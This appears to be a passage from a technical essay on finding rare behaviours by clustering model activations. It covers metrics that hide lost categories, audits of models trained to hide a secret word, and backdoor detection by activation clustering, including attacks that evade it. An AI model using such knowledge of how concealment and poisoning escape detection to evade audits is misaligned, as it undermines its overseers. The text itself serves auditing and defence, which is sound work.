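The comparison is still unfair to the SAE. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so the 20 shown to the judge were the nearest 0.01%. The SAE had 65,536 latents with only about 39 candidates each, so the top 20 for each latent included roughly half of its candidates, many of them weakly active. Earlier work had found that weakly active examples of a latent are often hard to interpret. Even with 2,048 clusters, the top 20 come from the nearest 0.4%. A fairer test would draw snippets from the same fraction of each cluster and each latent.

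The test also dropped clusters and latents with fewer than 20 distinct snippets. Latents had an average of 39 candidates each, so this cutoff may have excluded many of the rarer ones.

The 97% is good evidence that these clusters are coherent near their centres, but it doesn't measure coherence at their edges. The running example's cluster would pass easily because the 20 members nearest its centre all come from A. Using random members would lower the scores, but probably not because of C, which supplies only 0.4 of 20 random members on average. Repeating the test with the 20 members farthest from the centre would be more informative for an audit.

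### Several descriptions for one unit

Most labelling methods write one description per cluster or latent. Kopf and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, proposed writing several, because a single neuron or SAE latent often responds to unrelated content. Their method, PRISM, works as follows:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and find the excerpts in the top 1% by average activity of the chosen neuron or latent. Take 1,000 of them, spread evenly over that range.
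2. Convert the excerpts into vectors with a separate language model and sort them into five clusters with k-means.
3. Show a language model the 20 most active excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.

One way to test a description is to generate new texts that match it and compare the unit's activity on them with its activity on control texts. The score is the probability that a matching text activates the unit more than a control text does, so chance level for a single description is 0.5.

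| Units tested | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Method with one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five descriptions will usually score higher than a single description, even if none of the five is good. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as the competing method's 0.64 with one description. PRISM's best-of-five score of 0.85 is clearly above that baseline, so at least one of its descriptions usually fits the neuron. Its average description scores about as well as the competing method's single one. PRISM shows no clear advantage on SAE latents.

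PRISM can recover minority content if that content activates the unit strongly. Suppose a pattern appears in 2% of the excerpts in the top 1%, and in the same share at every activity level within that range. On average, the 20 most active excerpts would include only 0.4 with the pattern. The 1,000 excerpts that PRISM clusters would include about 20, which could form one of the five clusters.

The same idea would work on the running example if the researcher sampled the cluster's members at random instead of taking the 1% closest to the prototype. The closest 1% would be 46 members, none of them from C. A random sample of 1,000 members would include about 22 from C. In one dimension, merging those 22 with the nearest part of A would add roughly 100 to the squared error, while a fifth prototype for A would reduce it by only about 11. The best placement of prototypes therefore gives C its own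 small cluster, and one of the five descriptions would be about C. C would be less likely to get its own cluster if activations varied in many other directions.

PRISM clusters vectors from a separate language model. Rare content with an obvious topic may stand out more clearly there than in the original activations. But if the audited model treats a phrase in an unusual way that the other model doesn't share, the distinction may disappear. Kopf and colleagues also warn that their descriptions depend on the text collection and can miss patterns that are rare or absent in it.

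Longer lists of descriptions also take longer to read. For GPT-2 XL, Kopf and colleagues used k-means again to group the descriptions into 50 clusters, then had a language model name each cluster. This gives a convenient overview of what the neurons respond to. But a rare description can be absorbed into a larger cluster, just as a rare activation can, so an auditor would need to search the full list too.

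## What audits by clustering find, and how to test what they miss

Researchers have clustered neural network activations to find secret words, harmful prompts and tampered training data. They usually knew in advance what was there, so they could score the method. They also usually gave it plenty of examples to find, so an auditor looking for something rare can't assume the same method would work.

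### Secret words

Rumbelow tested Exemplar Partitioning on 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, a mid-sized language model. Each version has learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "book", without ever using it. The audit of each version works as follows:

1. Collect 500 transcripts of the hint game. Record the layer 32 activations at the two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns. These tokens are always the same, so they never contain the secret word.
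2. Partition the activations with p = 12, which gives between 42 and 121 regions.
3. Run the original Gemma model on the same transcripts. Keep only the regions that contain activations from the trained version and none from the original.
4. Label each remaining region with the vocabulary tokens whose vectors point most nearly in the direction of the region's average.

The secret word was some region's top token in 12 of the 21 models, and among some region's top four in 17. For "book" and "song", a region had related words such as "novels" and "musicians", which brings the total to 19. No region revealed "rock" or "salt", at this layer or at the six others that Rumbelow tried for those words.

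Rumbelow knew the answer when picking out the telling region in each of the 19 models, whereas an auditor would have to recognise it in the list. A rule that looked only at the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained version found 13 of the 21 words. It missed "blue", "cat", "chair" and "cloud", whose regions had between 5 and 75 members. Showing another model the tokens from the top region helped it guess three of the words but made it worse on two. For "chair", those tokens were "Sure" and "OK". Sorting by size is therefore a bad way to shorten the list, and with at most 121 regions, an auditor could read them all.

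The choice of layer also matters. The word "gold" was among the top three tokens at layers 16, 28, 32 and 36, but ranked below 8,000th at layers 20, 24 and 40. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to check several layers.

This is a good result for finding concealed information, but it doesn't test a rare category, because all 500 transcripts were games about the secret word. The small regions are also less impressive than they look, because each may be a small part of something present throughout the data. Every member count is a multiple of five, so the transcripts may well contain repeats, and a region of five could be a single distinct activation. The result also depended heavily on the comparison with the original model, which removed everything the two models had in common.

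### Harmful prompts

Rumbelow also partitioned the last-token activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign prompts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test covered each model before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Rumbelow measured the share of harmful prompts that fell in regions with no benign prompts.

Before tuning, this share was between 2% and 23% in Gemma, depending on the layer, and at most 53% in Llama. After tuning, it reached 99% in Gemma and 100% in Llama at the best layers. Gemma then had 37 regions containing only harmful prompts, with about 31 prompts each, and Llama had 91 with about 13 each.

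The harmful and benign prompts came from different collections, so the regions might reflect the style of each collection. As a check, Rumbelow ran k-means on the words in the prompts, with 161 clusters, and only 27% of the harmful prompts fell in clusters that contained only harmful prompts. But this comparison changed the clustering method as well as the data. The low shares before tuning are better evidence against this explanation, since those models received the same prompts.

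The regions show that the tuned models distinguish harmful prompts, but not how the models will respond to them. Llama answered 78 of the harmful prompts, and 75 of those were in regions containing only harmful prompts, so an auditor who looked only at the regions could not tell which prompts it answered.

Half of the prompts were harmful, so this doesn't test a rare category either. If only 12 had been harmful, they would probably have been spread thinly over the many kinds of harmful request that Llama separates, and several might each have ended up alone in a region. A region with one member is always wholly harmful or wholly benign, so the score could stay high even though an auditor couldn't tell these regions from outliers.

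### Tampered training data and hidden subclasses

An attacker who can add examples to a training set might put a sticker on pictures of stop signs and label them as speed limit signs. The trained network then misreads stop signs with the sticker but otherwise behaves normally. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed a way to find the added examples. They take all the training examples with one label, record the activations at the last hidden layer, reduce them to a few dimensions and run k-means with k = 2. The network gives the altered stop signs and the real speed limit signs the same label, but it uses different features of the images to do so, so their activations should differ.

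K-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone has tampered with the class. One way to detect tampering is to compare the clusters' sizes. Planted examples form a much smaller cluster, while an ordinary class tends to split roughly in half because k-means tends to divide a class with no distinct groups evenly, which is called the uniform effect.

It also limits the rule. Suppose a class has 10,000 genuine examples, and the planted ones are five standard deviations away, as in the running example. With 500 planted examples, k-means forms a cluster of about 620 around them, or 6% of the class, which looks suspicious. With 100, it produces clusters of 5,490 and 4,610, so the class looks clean.

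Activation clustering worked very well in the original tests, but on handwritten digits the planted examples made up roughly 10% of a class or more. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Qi and colleagues planted images that made up well under 1% of the training set, and gave some of them correct labels so that their activations would mix with those of genuine images. Activation clustering largely failed against these attacks. The small number of planted images and the correct labels both made detection harder, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

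A classifier can do well on a class overall but badly on one kind of image within it. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni et al., 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method for finding such groups without subclass labels and improving accuracy on them. GEORGE trains an ordinary classifier, clusters its activations separately within each class, and then trains a second classifier to do well even on the cluster where it performs worst. This raised accuracy on the worst subclass by up to 22 percentage points.

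Clustering within each class makes a rare subclass a larger share of the data being clustered. For example, one dataset has 4,795 training images of birds, and only 56 show water birds on a land background. These are 1.2% of all the images but 5% of the water bird images. An auditor could similarly divide activations by language, source or topic before clustering. This helps if the rare category is concentrated in one of the groups, but a behaviour spread evenly over all topics would be just as rare within each.

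### Solutions to mathematics problems

An audit can also look for structure without a particular target. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) clustered the solutions that eight language models wrote to 3,800 problems, to see whether they group by topic, such as geometry, or by approach, such as checking every case. They represented each solution as one vector, which recorded the average activity of each part of the model and a measure of that part's importance.

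They ran k-means separately for each model on each of five problem collections, 40 runs in total, and used the silhouette score to choose k between 5 and 12. The score was usually highest with very few clusters. For MATH, a collection of competition problems on six topics, the chosen k was the minimum of 5 for every model, so at least one topic had no cluster of its own in each of those runs.

They checked the clusters by geometry, meaning and response to changed prompts. For the geometric check, they compared each clustering's silhouette with those of 200 random divisions into clusters of the same sizes. The real clustering scored higher every time. This is weak evidence of real groups, because k-means would pass the same test on data without any. For example, splitting category A of the running example in two with k-means gives an average silhouette of about 0.54, while splitting it at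 random gives about 0. A fairer test would compare the real clustering with k-means clusters of artificial data that has the same overall spread but no groups.

Two language models checked whether each cluster had a clear meaning by reading the five solutions nearest its centre. A cluster passed if at least four of the five followed one specific approach. The judges passed 82% and 77% of the clusters, compared with 6% and 11% of control sets drawn at random from other clusters. The gap is large, but any five solutions close to the same point may resemble one another. Control sets made from a random solution and its nearest neighbours would show how much of the gap comes from the clustering rather than from closeness alone.

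The most informative check changed the prompts for 50 problems, either asking for a different approach or only rewording the problem. When the prompts asked for different approaches, the solutions fell into at least two clusters for 60 to 96% of the problems, depending on the model. In seven of the eight models, 70 to 84% of the reworded prompts stayed in the original cluster.

These two measures aren't directly comparable. In the smallest Qwen model, 72% of rewordings stayed in place. If the two rewordings of each problem moved independently, at least one would move in about 48% of problems. The figure for different approaches was 64%, so approach mattered only somewhat more than wording. The contrast was clearer in the next larger Qwen model, at 64% for different approaches against about 29% for rewordings.

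Goudarzi and colleagues also clustered the text of the solutions. In 82% of those clusters, more than 70% of the members came from one topic, compared with 37% of the clusters based on activations. Clustering by activations therefore seems to group solutions differently from clustering by text.

All of this concerns common approaches. The sample was balanced, with up to 200 problems per topic. If a model used some approach in 1% of its 1,200 solutions to MATH problems, that would be 12 solutions, compared with 240 in the average cluster. The approach could be missing from every label even if the clustering passed all the checks.

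Some methods go further and explicitly favour large clusters. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) collected 500 of a model's answers to the same question and clustered them by meaning and by the internal features that influenced them. Assigning an answer to a cluster with a share P of the total probability adds a penalty of −log P to the penalty for distance. This is 0.7 for a cluster with half of the probability and 4.6 for one with 1%. At one of their settings, a difference in meaning can add at most 2, so it can never by itself keep an answer in the 1% cluster rather than the larger one. Another step deletes clusters that reduce the error too little to justify keeping them, on the reasoning that they hold noise or outliers. These steps help summarise what the model usually does, but they could easily delete a rare and worrying answer.

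### Scores that hide a lost category

*Purity* is the share of activations that belong to the majority category of their cluster. In the running example, only the 100 members of C are outside their cluster's majority category, so the purity is 10,000/10,100, or 99%, even though C is lost.

The table shows the best placement of two prototypes when C has more members but stays at the same distance.

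| Members of C | Size of the cluster with C | C's share of that cluster | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,080 | 93% | 99.3% |
| 500 | 624 | 80% | 98.8% |
| 400 | 2,773 | 14% | 96.2% |
| 300 | 3,567 | 8% | 97.1% |
| 100 | 4,610 | 2% | 99.0% |

C has its own cluster only in the top two rows. Yet purity is higher when C has 100 members and is lost than when it has 500 and keeps its cluster, because losing a very rare category puts few members in the wrong cluster.

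It is better to report recall separately for each category. A category's recall is the share of its activations that fall in clusters where it is the majority. With 100 members, recall is 100% for A and 0% for C. An average over activations would again hide the 0% for C, so the report should list the categories with the lowest recall.

Entropy has a similar weakness. It measures, in bits, how uncertain a member's category is. For one cluster, it is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each category's share of the members, and the overall score is the average across clusters, weighted by cluster size. The running example scores 0.07 bits, close to the perfect score of 0.

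Suppose we sort two common categories of 6,000 and 4,000 activations and a rare one of 100 into two clusters (k = 2). Putting the rare category in with the 4,000 gives an entropy of about 0.07. Giving the rare category its own cluster and merging the two common ones gives about 0.96. Each option loses one category, but lower entropy is better, so the option with more even clusters scores much better. Xiong and colleagues found that entropy also favored more even clusters on real data. An auditor might well prefer to give the rare category its own cluster, because a reader can later notice two common categories in one cluster but would probably miss 100 rare activations among 4,000 others.

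Wu, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *External validation measures for K-means clustering*, compared eight common measures and found that only three detect the uniform effect. One is the *variation of information*, which is the uncertainty about an item's category given its cluster, plus the uncertainty about its cluster given its category. It is about 1.05 bits for the running example, compared with 0 for a perfect clustering, so it does reveal a problem. But 0.98 of those bits come from splitting A in half. If a third prototype gave C its own cluster and A stayed split, the score would improve only to about 0.99. An auditor can use this measure to detect that k-means has divided a common category, but it hardly depends on whether a rare one has its own cluster.

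### Matching each category to its best cluster

Researchers can also find the cluster that best fits each known category. The usual score is F1 = 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of the cluster that belongs to the category and r is the share of the category that falls in the cluster. C's best F1 is 0.04 with 100 members and 0.89 with 500. Unlike purity, this score drops sharply when C no longer has its own cluster.

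Averaging can still hide the drop. A's best F1 is 0.71, and the plain average for A and C is 0.38, but the frequency-weighted average is 0.70. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* reports frequency-weighted F1 for its concept detectors, some of which use k-means prototypes. Weighting by frequency is reasonable for predicting how often a detector will be right, but the result barely reflects performance on the rarest concepts.

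A category may also match several clusters together better than any single one. In the example with eight colours and three languages, the clustering with 24 prototypes spread French over eight clusters. Together they match French perfectly, but the best single cluster has an F1 of only 0.22. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for finding such combinations, using SAE latents instead of clusters, and photographs in which people had annotated attributes such as the colour of a bird's wings. For each attribute, the procedure picks the latent that fits it best, sets aside the images that this latent covers, and picks the next latent for the rest. It stops when the combined F1 no longer improves or when it reaches a limit, which is usually three latents but would have to be eight to match all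 of French in the example above.

A larger dictionary is more likely to produce a match by chance, and even untrained SAEs scored higher as their size increased. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. For clusters, the equivalent baseline is a random division into clusters of the same sizes.

They average over attributes, so each one counts equally however rare it is. Rare attributes can still score badly. For birds with purple underparts, none of the four images that most activated the matched latents showed the attribute. They think this is because the data contains few such birds. This is only one example, and plotting every attribute's score against its frequency would show how general the pattern is.

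A good match can also be misleading. The latent matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one without a visible ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues edited images to change a single attribute, then checked whether the matched latents switched on or off. For one type of SAE trained on bird photographs, the matching score generally rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, while the score on edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. An auditor working with text could run a similar test with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.

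### Repeated runs

Running the clustering with several random seeds shows which clusters depend on chance. Rumbelow's stability score estimates this from a single run of Exemplar Partitioning. The run with the lowest squared error may have lost a rare category, so it helps to record recall for rare categories in every run and to look at small clusters from all the runs.

Runs can agree with each other and all miss the same category. With C at a distance of 5 and k = 2, every run ends with the same two clusters, apart from small differences due to sampling, and C is lost every time.

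### Planting a known category

All of these scores need known categories, which an auditor looking for unknown behaviour doesn't have. The auditor can add some:

1. Choose a kind of input that resembles the behaviour of concern, and collect a few thousand different examples of it. Make sure that the original data contain few or none.
2. Add examples to the raw data at falling frequencies, such as 10,000, 3,000, 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 per million activations.
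3. At each frequency, run the whole process without changes, including sampling, filtering, clustering and labelling. Repeat it with different seeds and different examples.
4. Record how many planted activations reach the clustering step, their recall and best F1, and whether someone who doesn't know about them notices them in the labels or in the members shown.
5. Find the lowest frequency at which the planted category reliably keeps its cluster, and the lowest at which the reader notices it.

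The table of purities above is a small version of this test. At that distance and with k = 2, C loses its cluster when its size falls below a threshold somewhere between 400 and 500 members for every 10,000 of A. Recall collapses abruptly there, so it's worth testing more frequencies around that threshold.

The rough formula for repeated halving gives a starting estimate of the limit. For a category five standard deviations away, the estimate is about 520 activations per million for k = 50, 51 for k = 500 and 12 for k = 2,048. Because clusters halve in steps, the limit could be up to twice as high even if the formula's assumptions hold. Sampling and filtering can raise it further. If the measured limit is much higher than predicted, the count from the fourth step shows whether the activations were lost before or during clustering.

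The planted examples have to be realistic. Repeating one text a thousand times gives a thousand identical activations, which are much easier to separate than those of a varied category. Examples that an auditor invents may also be more distinctive than examples of a real hidden behaviour. It would be sensible to plant several categories, some deliberately subtle, and report a limit for each. The AuditBench models could supply realistic examples, because their planted behaviours are known.

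Existing studies could be extended in the same way. Researchers could repeat the harmful-prompt experiment with all 1,176 benign prompts but only 118 harmful ones, and then 12, counting only regions with at least a few members. They could repeat the secret-word experiment with hint games as 1% of the transcripts, then 0.1%, and ordinary conversations as the rest. Either experiment would show how much the original success depended on the target being common.

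A few runs aren't enough to show that a method is reliable. Even if the planted category keeps its cluster in all 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the real audit, the auditor should use a clustering made without the planted examples, because those examples may have taken prototypes from other categories.

### What a missing cluster means

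If no cluster shows a worrying behaviour, the behaviour may be absent from the data. It may also be too rare, too weak or too similar to something common to form its own cluster, or sampling and filtering may have removed it. Or the network may not distinguish it at the layer and tokens that the auditor recorded. The behaviour was certainly present in the models that had learned to hide the words "rock" and "salt", but the audit found no region that revealed it.

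A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, helps distinguish these explanations. If a probe can pick out the planted examples in new data but they have no cluster, the activations contain the distinction and the clustering lost it. Klotz and colleagues trained such probes for their annotated attributes, and all their SAEs scored well below the probes on the bird photographs. If the probe fails too, using more prototypes is unlikely to help, and the auditor should try other layers or tokens. A probe needs labelled examples, though, so an auditor can't use one to find a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

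The planted test shows how strongly the lack of a cluster suggests that a behaviour is absent or very rare. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a behaviour occurs in at least 100 of every million activations. If the method finds 95% of similar planted categories at that frequency, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it finds 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 8%. Neither figure applies to behaviours that are rarer than the planted examples or harder to distinguish from ordinary activations.
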